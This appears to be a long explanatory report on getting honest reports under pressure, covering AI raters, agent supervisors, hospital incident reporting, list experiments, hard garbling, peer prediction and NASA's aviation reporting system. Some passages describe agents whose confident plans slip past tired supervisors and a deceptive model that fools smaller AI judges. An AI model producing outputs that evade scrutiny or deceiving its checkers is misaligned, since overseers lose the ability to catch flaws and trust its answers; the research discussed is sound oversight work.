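Using the median limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating. If five raters give caution weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.52 and the median is 0.5. If the last rater claims a weight of 9 instead, the average rises to 2.14 but the median stays at 0.5. The rater at 0.2 could raise the median by claiming a high weight, but that would move it further from the 0.2 she wants.

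With limited data, a rater might still gain a little from lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The most she can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The method's chatbot gets closer to the best one for the group as the number of raters and the number of comparisons per rater increase, but the comparisons per rater have to grow faster. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each has to make about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the guarantee unchanged. The method therefore suits a small panel of long-term raters better than a crowd who each do a few tasks.

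The paper's results depend on demanding assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of traits that the developer already knows. Each rater's comparisons must cover the range of behaviours that the chatbot might learn. The developer must also be able to adjust every trait independently, for example by making the chatbot as cautious as anyone likes without making it less detailed. Dana and Eli's two answers violate this last assumption, as do many real answers. The paper proves its results mathematically and doesn't test them on people.

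*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies how to combine raters' preferences, setting aside the problem of estimating them. Its main example is *random dictatorship*, in which the developer draws one rater at random and follows her preferences. Raters have no reason to lie, because a rater's report matters only if the developer draws her, and in that case the truth gets her what she wants. The drawback is that other people may not share the chosen rater's preferences.

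None of these methods would help with the frightened raters in the ibuprofen example. There, 51 of 100 raters report that they prefer B, so the median rater appears to prefer B, and a random draw would pick B 51% of the time. The median protects against a few people with extreme demands, but fear can push many people slightly in the same direction. A strategyproof method doesn't remove the reason to lie either, because a rater who fears her employer cares about her score and not about what the chatbot learns.

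It is also unclear how many paid raters try to steer chatbots. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as answering strategically once they understand how a developer combines their answers. Many of the workers in the American survey couldn't find out how their employer judged them, so few are likely to know how the reward model weights their votes. Organised groups of users, like those who taught Tay to post racist messages, seem a more realistic threat.

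### Supervisors who stop paying attention

AI systems increasingly work as *agents*, which carry out tasks in many steps and ask a person to approve some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at reviewing these steps as they do more of it. An agent produces plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and nearly all of its requests are harmless, so people start to approve them without looking closely. Over time, they may also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept them in practice.

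A supervisor's inattention becomes a training problem if developers treat approval as a sign of success. Suppose an agent submits 100 plans and 10 of them have a serious flaw. An alert supervisor catches eight of the flaws and approves 92 plans. A tired one catches two and approves 98. The approval rate is six points higher, but eight flawed plans go ahead instead of two. If short, confident summaries make supervisors less attentive, they will be approved more often than detailed plans with the same flaws, and training will produce more of them, which will leave the next supervisor with even less to catch her attention.

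Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential loop and don't measure it, though there is evidence for some of its parts. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted AI models that flattered them, and another study in which people gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Programmers who supervise coding agents also report struggling to stay engaged. The missing evidence is an experiment that trains an agent on tired people's approvals and checks whether its plans become harder to scrutinise.

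Developers could also weaken the loop by relying less on human approval, and many already use AI systems to grade some answers. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further loss of human control, but it would also reduce the influence of any one tired rater. Whether the result is better depends on what the AI graders learned from, which may include older human ratings.

A supervisor may approve a flawed plan because they are too tired to notice the flaw, or because they noticed it but are afraid to mention it. Fatigue makes approval more likely, but the effect of fear depends on what lowers the supervisor's score. A supervisor with a speed target may approve too much, while one who is blamed for every accident may reject good plans. Confidentiality might help frightened supervisors speak up, but it doesn't reduce fatigue.

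Monitoring reviewers for fatigue can lead them to fake attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest detecting fatigue by tracking how long people spend on each review and planting deliberate errors to see who notices. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data in performance reviews, and that Goodhart's law applies to it. A supervisor who knows that software times her reviews can leave each plan open for three minutes while she looks at her phone, and the log will look the same as if she had read it carefully.

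## Telling fewer problems from fewer honest reports

When incident reports fall, a hospital may have become safer, or its nurses may be reporting fewer of the incidents that occur. Suppose nurses at the invented hospital filed 200 reports in the year before the AI ratings began and 120 in the year after. The 40% drop alone wouldn't show managers which had happened. To investigate, they could pay auditors to look for incidents without using the reports, and then check how many of those incidents nurses had reported.

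| | Year before the ratings | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 200 | 120 |
| Share of audited incidents that nurses had reported | 80% | 40% |
| Estimated incidents (reports divided by share) | 250 | 300 |

Incidents therefore rose by a fifth while reports fell by two-fifths.

### What the audit has to get right

The estimate is right only if nurses report the incidents that auditors find as often as they report incidents in general. Auditors have to choose charts at random rather than start with the nurses who have bad ratings. They also need to define an incident the same way in both years, and the same way the nurses' form does. Each report must describe a different, real incident. If 20 of the 120 reports were duplicates, the estimate for the second year would drop to 250 and the apparent rise would disappear.

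It is harder to ensure that an auditor's chance of finding an incident doesn't depend on whether a nurse reported it. Nurses write much of the chart, so one who wants to hide a double dose may leave it out of both the chart and the incident system. If nurses had hidden another 100 incidents this way, the audit would still give an estimate of 300 when the true number was 400. Checking records that nurses don't write, such as laboratory results and the pharmacy's stock counts, reduces this problem.

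The audit also has to be large enough. If auditors found only 50 incidents in each year, sampling error alone would put the true number between about 220 and 290 in the first year and between about 220 and 450 in the second. An audit that small would leave little doubt that nurses were reporting a smaller share of incidents, but it couldn't establish that incidents had risen.

Even a perfect audit can't show why reporting fell. The ratings might have caused the drop, but so might a longer form or many new staff who don't know the procedure.

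### Exempting some wards from the ratings

To find out whether the ratings made nurses report less, the hospital could pick half its wards at random and stop rating the nurses there for a year. A longer form would affect both halves equally, so it couldn't explain a difference between them. The hospital should compare the share of audited incidents that nurses report, because the number of reports can mislead here too. A rated nurse who double-checks every dose files fewer reports because she makes fewer errors. If nurses report 70% of audited incidents on unrated wards and 40% on rated ones, the ratings have lowered reporting by 30 percentage points. With only a few wards in each half, though, one unusually frank charge nurse could account for much of the gap.

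Random assignment also fails if people can choose what enters the experiment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. From August 2025, 57 experienced developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

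The raw results suggested that AI made tasks 18% quicker for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and 4% quicker for new recruits, but both results were also consistent with no effect. METR (2026) concluded that the real speedup was probably larger, since the missing people and tasks were the ones AI helped most. In the hospital, nurses who make more errors than their colleagues might ask to move to an exempt ward. Counting every nurse in the group where she started would reduce the distortion, but it wouldn't help with nurses who resigned.

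### The music player experiment

Researchers can also leave a system unchanged and vary only what they tell people about it, as Treiman and colleagues did with AI training. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues used this method in an early experiment on whether people act to shape what a recommendation algorithm learns about them. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657.

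Participants used a specially built music player for two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others understood that the researchers wanted to learn what the general population likes. Before the second session, one group heard that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another heard that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and a third heard nothing about how it learned. The player actually chose songs at random in both sessions, so any differences in the groups' behaviour couldn't be due to an algorithm choosing different music for them.

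People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. The group told nothing about what mattered fell about halfway between. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

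Two results suggest that participants weren't simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People who read the instructions about listening time clicked "like" and "dislike" less often than people who were told nothing, even though those instructions never mentioned likes. People who expected recommendations also used the pause and rewind controls more, which no instructions had mentioned. The evidence on listening time itself is weaker, since its average didn't clearly differ between the three groups.

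The experiment is good evidence that people's behaviour depends on what they think an algorithm learns from. It is weaker evidence of distortion, because someone who hears that likes count may just click "like" on more of the songs she really does like. That would make the record of her taste more complete, and the researchers had no separate measure of taste to check the record against. Some participants did describe distortion in a survey afterwards. Nearly half said they tried to shape their recommendations on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked because they didn't want too many more of them, which would lead an algorithm to conclude wrongly that they disliked those things.

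Later work looked at people who try to influence what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users of online platforms. Most had deliberately shaped their own feeds, and 32 had tried to shape other people's. One respondent ignored content, hoping the platform would show it to fewer people. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to stop the platform from suppressing marginalised groups. A like given for such reasons is poor evidence of what the person enjoys. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked people, and AI models that imitate them, about strategic behaviour. These surveys depend on people's own accounts, whereas Cen and colleagues also observed what people did.

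A hospital that copied the music experiment would have to tell some nurses that their reports affect their ratings and tell others that theirs don't. Both statements would need to be true, since staff would remember being lied to.

### When the comparison group is afraid too

The hospital could also ask staff whether they have seen a serious error this year, giving half of them a form that asks for their name and the other half an anonymous form. Suppose 50% of staff have seen such an error, but only 20% say so on the named form. If everyone trusted the anonymous form, 45% would say so there, and the 25-point gap would measure how much being identifiable reduces reporting.

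But if only one in five people given the anonymous form trust it, 25% of the group given that form will admit to having seen an error, and the gap shrinks to 5 points. Managers might conclude that staff have little to fear, when most are too frightened to believe the promise of anonymity. Their distrust may well be reasonable, since the form may arrive through a personal link or require a work login, and on a small ward a job title and a shift can identify someone.

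One check is to vary how convincing the anonymity is. Some staff could answer through the hospital's website and others on paper forms that an outside university collects in a sealed box. If a larger share of the paper group admits to seeing errors, staff probably didn't trust the website. If the shares are the same, staff may trust both methods or neither. A higher number isn't necessarily more accurate, because anonymity also makes it safer to invent a complaint about a colleague.

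Exempt wards can have a similar problem, known as *spillover*, in which a treatment also affects people who were not supposed to receive it. Suppose nurses reported 80% of incidents before the ratings began, and rated wards now report 40%. Nurses on exempt wards hear what happens to their rated colleagues, expect the ratings to come back next year, and report only 50%. The measured effect would be 10 percentage points, when the real effect is 40. Cen and colleagues note that their comparison may understate the effect for a similar reason, since people used to managing their Spotify recommendations may have done so out of habit even when they expected no recommendations.

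Audits from before the ratings would reveal the problem, because the exempt wards' reporting would have fallen from 80% to 50%. But another change that year might have caused the fall, and the comparison group was meant to rule that out. The hospital could instead exempt a whole site, where nurses have less contact with rated colleagues, and promise in writing that the exemption will last for several years. It would then need several sites to make a fair comparison. Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect, for instance if rated nurses stop reporting in protest at their colleagues' exemption.

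### Outcomes and suspicious clusters

The hospital can also test for this without an experiment, by checking reports against an outcome that reporters have little control over. For example, the drug naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and the pharmacy records how much of it each ward uses. If reports of opioid errors halve while naloxone use stays the same, nurses are probably reporting a smaller share of the errors. The comparison covers only one type of error, and naloxone use could also stay the same if there were fewer errors but the patients were sicker. Managers would also have to keep naloxone use out of the ratings, because a nurse whose score fell with every dose would have a reason to delay giving it, which is much worse than a missing report.

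Another sign is a cluster of results just past a threshold. In the earlier example of an employer with a pass mark of 70, applicants with true scores above 50 but below 70 exaggerated just enough to pass. If there are 10 applicants at each whole-number score, 200 of them will claim exactly 70 and nobody will claim 51 to 69. The width of the gap shows how far applicants are willing to exaggerate, but not which 10 of the 200 are telling the truth.

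Real data would be messier, because some people misjudge the threshold or aim slightly above it to avoid suspicion. A cluster can also have an honest cause, since students who need 70 to pass may study just enough to get 70. The method needs a threshold that people know about, because if a rating rises smoothly with every missing report, nurses have a reason to stay silent but no cluster forms.

### List experiments

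The hospital could also run a list experiment, the method that Blair and colleagues reviewed, in which people say only how many statements are true of them. A random half of the nurses would get four ordinary statements, such as "I worked a night shift last month", and the other half would get the same four plus "I left a medication error unreported". The estimated share of nurses who did so is

(average count on the long list) − (average count on the short list).

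If the averages are 2.2 and 1.9, the estimate is 30%. Suppose only 10% admit it when the hospital asks another random group directly. The 20-point difference estimates the share of nurses who conceal it when asked directly, but it doesn't show whether they do so because of the ratings.

*Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to language models, sets out two assumptions behind the formula. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people respond to the others, and people must give an honest total. A nurse who is frightened by the fifth statement and answers "zero" breaks the second assumption. The list also fails to protect someone to whom all five statements apply, because a total of five reveals that the sensitive one is true. Researchers therefore choose ordinary statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

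This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 nurses on each list and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Asking all 1,000 directly would reduce the margin to about 3 points, but the estimate could still be wrong because that margin doesn't account for dishonest answers. A *double list* improves precision with the same number of people by giving each of them two different lists, only one of which includes the sensitive statement. Everyone then contributes to two estimates, which the researchers average.

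In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used this design with 2,500 people on Prolific, a paid survey site. They asked 504 directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study there, and gave the other 1,996 double lists. The researchers point out that their statement about using AI doesn't specify whether the study allowed it, so it also covers people who did nothing wrong. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024), an earlier list experiment, found that Vietnamese undergraduates concealed cheating with AI when asked directly.

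### Employees who exaggerate what AI does for them

To find out whether an AI system is worth its price, employers often ask the people who use it, but those people may have reasons to say what their employers want to hear. In November, *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them. Later that month, *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) described similar behaviour, based on a September poll by Visier, a workforce analytics company. Hale's article may have drawn on a different poll. Of the 1,000 American workers Visier polled, 48% admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders. According to Visier, this was more common where employers required staff to use AI or seemed to judge them on it.

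Visier's figure is about use and skill, so it includes people who pretend to use a chatbot every day but have never claimed that it saves them time. Such figures also depend heavily on the question asked. In a Howdy.com survey reported by HR Dive, only one in six workers said they sometimes pretended to use AI.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), the software company WalkMe found that the share of American workers who admitted they had pretended to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45% in 2025 to 28% in 2026. Perhaps fewer people pretend now because more of them have used AI. Or perhaps pretending has become more embarrassing to admit, in which case the survey has the same problem as the hospital's incident reports.

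Other workers hide how much AI helps them. Trattner (2026), in *The question behind AI panic*, cites a survey of 6,000 people by Glean, a workplace AI company. Among those who said AI helped them do more and better work, 36% hid how much it helped. Trattner compares them with factory workers a century ago who worked slowly on purpose, because employers would cut the pay per item if they found out how much workers could produce.

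Employees may also worry about their reputation. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% if they had. Students seem to have similar concerns. In an anonymous survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates, 60% said they used AI, but 90% thought the average student did. The Hechinger Report notes that students might be under-reporting their own use, overestimating other students' use, or both. The researchers titled their paper *Underreporting of AI Use*, according to the University of Chicago.

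An employer could therefore get the right average from reports that are nearly all wrong. If half the staff overstate the time AI saves them by two hours and the other half understate it by two hours, the errors cancel out. But a developer who used the individual reports to learn which tasks AI does well would still be misled.

Managers' opinions don't settle whether fewer reported problems mean fewer problems or less honest reporting. In a survey by the software company Asana, executives gave their organisations 75 out of 100 for how well they were putting AI to use, while workers gave them 58 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*). The gap was about 23 points in organisations with at least 1,000 employees and 12 in smaller ones. The wider gap in larger organisations would make sense if reports became more positive at each layer of management, but executives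 may also be more optimistic or have chosen the systems themselves. An analysis of about 10,000 earnings calls, published in Fortune (2026), found that managers' consistently upbeat tone about AI had no significant relationship to productivity.

A better check is to measure the work. In METR's first experiment, in early 2025, AI made developers' tasks take 19% longer, yet on average the developers overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. They gave their estimates to researchers rather than to their bosses, so much of the error was probably sincere. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10 times or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that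 both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment.

An employer therefore can't assume that staff are lying when their claims exceed the measured savings. To separate mistakes from flattery, it could tell a random half of them that their manager will see their answers and the other half that only outside researchers will. Suppose AI saves an hour a week, but people claim three hours to the researchers and five to their manager. Then two of the four extra hours are probably honest error and the other two flattery. But if staff don't trust the researchers to keep their answers private, they will claim five hours to both, and all four extra hours will look like honest error.

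## Ways to keep honest reporting safe and worthwhile

A promise to keep answers private encourages honesty only if respondents believe it. In *Randomized Response*, Warner (1965) proposed a survey method in which the interviewer never learns the respondent's secret, so respondents don't have to trust anyone to keep it.

Suppose the invented hospital wants to know how many nurses have hidden a medication error. Each nurse uses a spinner that nobody else can see. It has a 75% chance of pointing to "I have hidden an error" and otherwise points to "I have never hidden an error". She says only whether the statement it points to is true of her, so a "yes" could come from a nurse who has hidden an error or from one who hasn't.

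The hospital can still estimate the total. If the spinner points to the sensitive statement with probability *p*, then

true share = (share of "yes" answers − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1).

If 35% of nurses say "yes", the estimate is (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5 = 20%.

The spinner adds noise, so the hospital needs more respondents. Warner calculated that when half the population has the trait and *p* is 75%, about 400 people are needed to match the precision of 100 honest answers to a direct question. But people may lie when asked directly, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias this causes. In one of his examples, 60% of people belong to a group and a tenth of its members deny it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents and *p* at 70%, the average squared error of the randomised method is 40% of the direct question's.

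### Moving the randomness into the software

A frightened nurse can ignore the spinner and give whichever answer sounds innocent. The same problem arises in another version of the method, where respondents roll a die in secret, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. A nurse who has never hidden an error may not want to say "yes" because she rolled a 2. If many nurses refuse, most of the remaining "yes" answers come from people who have hidden an error. Saying "yes" then becomes riskier, and more people stop doing it.

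*Hard garbling* avoids this by having the survey software add the noise. The software keeps every "yes" and records a random share of "no" answers as "yes". Suppose that share is 20% and 200 of 1,000 nurses say "yes".

| | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who said "yes" | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Nurses who said "no" | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

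The hospital sees that 36% of the records say "yes". To recover the share of nurses who said it, the hospital subtracts the garbling rate and divides by the share of "no" answers that the software leaves alone:

(0.36 − 0.20)/0.80 = 20%.

Of the 360 recorded "yes" answers, 200 (56%) are genuine, so a manager who obtained the records couldn't be confident that any particular nurse had said "yes". Even if every nurse said "no", about a fifth of the recorded answers would still be "yes", so the protection doesn't depend on other nurses being willing to say "yes".

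The estimate from 1,000 nurses has a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for honest direct answers. The hospital would have to ask 2,250 nurses to bring the margin back down to 2.5. The extra noise matters much more for rare events. If only 2% of nurses had something to report, the garbled survey would need 13 or 14 times as many people as a direct one.

The software can avoid most of this loss by garbling a fixed number of records instead of deciding separately whether to garble each one. The survey then needs only 25% more people, however rare the event is. But this protects people less. If a manager sees the records of a ten-person team and knows that the software preset exactly two of them to "yes", a third "yes" proves that somebody complained.

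Repeated surveys also weaken the protection. If the software makes a new random choice of nurses every month, a nurse who says "yes" all year will have 12 "yes" answers recorded in a row, which almost never happens to someone who says "no". The software could instead choose the same nurses every month, but the hospital would never learn anything from those nurses' answers.

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compared these methods in the laboratory. Their theory predicted that randomised response would be no better than direct questions for people who fear retaliation, because they can ignore the instructions. Hard garbling beat direct questions, but randomised response also worked better than predicted. Randomised response may still be the better choice for a one-off survey run by strangers, because respondents can see their own die but have to trust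 the software to add noise.

### The garment factory experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested hard garbling on workers with real reasons to stay silent. They worked with a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated their workers. Outside working hours, interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers from two plants and asked each whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Workers knew that senior managers would see the combined results.

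The researchers randomly varied three features of the call, in nine combinations:

- The software either recorded answers as given or garbled 20% of the "no" answers.
- The interviewer either went straight to the survey or first built rapport by chatting about subjects such as family and hobbies, in a short or a long version.
- The interviewer either asked for the worker's team and supervisor or left those questions out.

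The comparison group had no garbling and no extra chat, and did name their teams.

| Type of harassment | Reported in comparison group | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

The relative increases are so large partly because the starting figures are small. The comparison group had about 400 people, so only six or seven reported physical harassment, and about as many reported sexual harassment. The increases in percentage points are a better guide but are also uncertain. For sexual harassment, the published standard error implies a range of about 2.5 to 7 points. In a later presentation, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) used the more cautious calculation they had originally planned, which widens the range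 to about 1 to 9 points. All three increases remain statistically significant.

Neither building rapport nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect. Chatting may even have put some men off, perhaps because all the interviewers were women, but too few men took part to be sure.

Workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, so the researchers checked whether they understood the garbling. About 91% answered both test questions correctly. When the researchers counted everyone who made a mistake as reporting no harassment, the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

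The garbling script also told workers that it was "safe to report an issue", which might by itself have encouraged them to report. To test this, the interviewers asked everyone one more sensitive question without garbling, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave. The garbling group complained no more than the others, which suggests that workers were responding to the specific protection. Boudreau and colleagues don't consider the matter settled, and suggest testing whether the same script works as well with a garbling rate of only 1 in 100. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau (2026) registered a follow-up that compares higher and lower garbling rates, with a target of 5,377 workers.

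Nobody checked the additional reports against another source. The researchers assume that false accusations were rare because victims face stigma and complaining in the survey brought no reward. They also looked for signs that ambitious workers were trying to bring down their supervisors. If they were, garbling should have had more effect on workers with enough schooling for promotion, but the researchers found no consistent pattern.

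### What an employer can do with a garbled report

The researchers also used the garbled answers to estimate how harassment was spread across teams. In 40% of teams, at least one of the surveyed workers reported sexual harassment. Among those teams, only 8% had a second worker who did. An employer that investigates only after two complaints would therefore miss most cases. However, the analysis covered about seven workers per team, while teams had 53 members on average, so someone who looks like the only victim on a team may have had harassed teammates who weren't interviewed.

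A garbled "yes" is weak evidence against any particular supervisor, so Boudreau and colleagues suggest mild responses, such as a training seminar or a more thorough yearly review, and consider dismissal inappropriate. Even mild responses could lead supervisors to threaten harsher retaliation, or workers to use the deniability to accuse innocent people. The experiment can't show whether the gains would last if reports had such consequences, because a report only slightly changed the totals that managers saw. The manufacturer's longer-term aim was to link workers' continuous feedback to managers' incentives, which would be a much harder test.

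Anyone who trains an AI on garbled records also needs to know the garbling rate. A model trained on the hospital's records without correcting for the garbling would learn that 36% of nurses had hidden errors. The correction works for groups of records, so the hospital could use the records to find dangerous wards or shifts, but not to rate individual nurses.

### Limiting what one report can change

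*Differential privacy* measures the protection that noise provides. A computation is differentially private if changing one person's report can't multiply the probability of any result by more than e^ε. The smaller ε is, the less one report can affect the result. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) explains that randomised response meets a *local* version of this standard, which applies to each answer before anyone collects it. With Warner's spinner at 75%, a nurse who has hidden an error is three times as likely to say "yes" as one who hasn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

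Hard garbling doesn't meet the standard, because a recorded "no" proves that the person said "no". That is acceptable when only a "yes" is dangerous, but it would be a problem if the hospital punished nurses for failing to report something their colleagues had seen.

The limit weakens the motive to lie because lying can barely change the outcome. Suppose a nurse fears that honest incident reports will lead the hospital to close her ward, a loss she values at 100 units. If she stays silent, the chance of closure is 5%. Without privacy, her report might raise it to 20%, which adds 15 units to her expected loss. If the hospital bases its decision on a differentially private analysis with ε at 0.1, her report can raise the chance to at most about 5.5%, which adds about half a unit. She will report if honesty is worth more to her than that.

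Differential privacy makes honest reporting safer but doesn't make it more rewarding, because the same limit applies to the good a report can do. If a colleague wants the hospital to close a dangerous ward, her report changes the chance of closure by at most about half a percentage point, and she may decide that it isn't worth filling in the form.

The loss of precision depends on where the noise is added. If a trusted organisation collects honest answers from 1,000 nurses and adds noise only to the total, an ε of 0.1 typically moves the result by about one percentage point. If the nurses don't trust anyone with their answers and each randomises their own with a spinner that gives the same protection, the margin of error is more than 60 points. Kancharla and Kang (2021) adapted the idea for experiments, designing a differentially private trial for educational programmes, whose participants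 may not want to share how they responded.

In the nurses' case, the guarantee would cover the published result but wouldn't protect nurses from a manager who reads the original reports. It also can't protect a nurse from her own safety rating, because a rating that barely depended on her reports would give managers almost no information about her. The approach suits a model trained on many people's data, such as a chatbot trained on users' conversations. Even there, it limits each person's influence but not the combined influence of many people. If 30% of raters rate cautiously, as in the ibuprofen example, a differentially private reward model will still learn their caution.

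### Paying for honesty without knowing the truth

Bonuses for agreement push people with minority views to lie. *Peer prediction* avoids this by paying a rater for how much her answer helps to predict a colleague's, whether or not the two match.

Suppose raters check a chatbot's medical answers for mistakes that are easy to miss, and they call 10% of the answers flawed. When one rater finds a mistake, a colleague who independently checks the same answer finds one only 40% of the time. A bonus for matching the colleague's rating would therefore reward the first rater for hiding the mistake.

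The payment rule in Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, fixes this. The rater's score is

ln(probability of the colleague's answer, given hers / probability of the colleague's answer without hers).

If both raters say "flawed", the score is ln(40%/10%) = 1.39. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| Rater's answer | Colleague says "flawed" | Colleague says "fine" |
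|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| "Fine" | −0.41 | 0.04 |

A rater who finds a mistake can expect an average reward of 0.31 for reporting it and −0.14 for hiding it. A rater who finds none also does better by being honest. Agreement on a rare report is rewarded far more than agreement on a common one, which makes up for the risk of being the only rater to report a mistake.

The scores in the table create a new temptation to collude, because raters who all agree to say "flawed" every time would score 1.39 for every answer. Qiu and colleagues remove this temptation by having a separate *expert*, who is scored on accuracy, estimate the probabilities. If every rater always says "flawed", the expert predicts this with certainty before seeing any rater's answer, so the answer doesn't change the prediction and the rater scores ln(1) = 0.

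Under this rule, no rater gains by lying if the others are honest, and honest answers earn an average score at least as high as any other stable pattern of answers. But it is also stable for every rater to always say "flawed". If all her colleagues do this, a rater scores zero whether or not she reads the chatbot's answers, so her score gives her no reason to read them.

The guarantee also assumes that raters have only their opinions to go on. Suppose they agree to call every long answer flawed and every short one fine, and half the answers are long. Their reports then match perfectly while still varying from answer to answer, so they score ln(100%/50%) = 0.69 each time. Honest raters in the example average about 0.04. Raters can coordinate like this without an agreement if they all expect each other to use the same obvious cue, such as which answer looks safer.

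The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, instead compares people's answers with their predictions of how others will answer. An answer earns a higher score if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% of raters call a reply condescending and the average prediction was 15%, those raters score ln(30%/15%) = 0.69. The other raters score ln(70%/85%) = −0.19. Raters also earn a separate reward for accurate predictions.

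The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds a reply condescending will usually expect that view to be more common than someone who doesn't. She should therefore expect the crowd to underestimate how common her view is, so she can expect to do best by answering truthfully. This reasoning requires many respondents with similar background beliefs. It may also be hard to explain to a rater who has just lost money for a sincere opinion.

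Qiu and colleagues applied peer prediction to language models instead of people. Some models answered questions, and others acted as the experts. Malicious training had made one model less truthful. Retraining it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and the retrained model had 8 billion. The usual alternative, in which one AI model judges another's answers, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the gap in size grew.

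This is encouraging for developers who have to check models that are more capable than their checkers. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, who can talk to each other, get tired, worry about losing their accounts and paste in a chatbot's answers. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on one platform used language models to cheat on a summarising task. Two raters who copy from the same chatbot will agree without using their own judgement. The paper adapts peer prediction to this problem by assuming that the employer has samples of low-effort answers, such as the chatbot's. The employer can then look for agreement between raters that those samples don't explain.

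Peer prediction also pays too little to help someone who is afraid. A bonus of a few cents won't persuade a rater to give an unpopular answer if she thinks it could end her contract.

### Keeping learning separate from judging

An organisation can also reduce fear by sending reports to someone with no power over the people who write them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, began a voluntary safety reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works.

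Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name, which NASA can use to ask for more details. NASA stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Its staff also delete anything else that could identify the people involved before sharing what they learned. The FAA promises not to ask who filed a report, and a federal regulation bars it from using the reports to punish anyone, though this protection doesn't cover information about crimes or accidents. The FAA says NASA has never breached reporters' confidentiality.

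According to FAA guidance, the FAA pays for the system, so NASA is not financially independent of the FAA. But NASA doesn't allow the system's analysts or managers to have ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

Reporting also earns pilots something. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, a pilot can show the stamped strip and avoid a fine or suspension. Four conditions apply:

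1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have become aware of it.

The pilot avoids the penalty, but the finding of a violation still goes on her record, according to the pilots' association AOPA. The system also doesn't protect someone who reports a crime or an accident. NASA tells people not to send such reports, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with the name attached.

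These rules are stronger than Meta's promise to keep recorded keystrokes out of performance reviews. Meta held the data and could also dismiss people, so employees had to trust it not to use the data against them. To punish someone over a report, the FAA would have to break a regulation and obtain a name that NASA no longer has. The protection is still expanding. In October 2026, the FAA issued an order covering certain safety information that industry groups share, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026).

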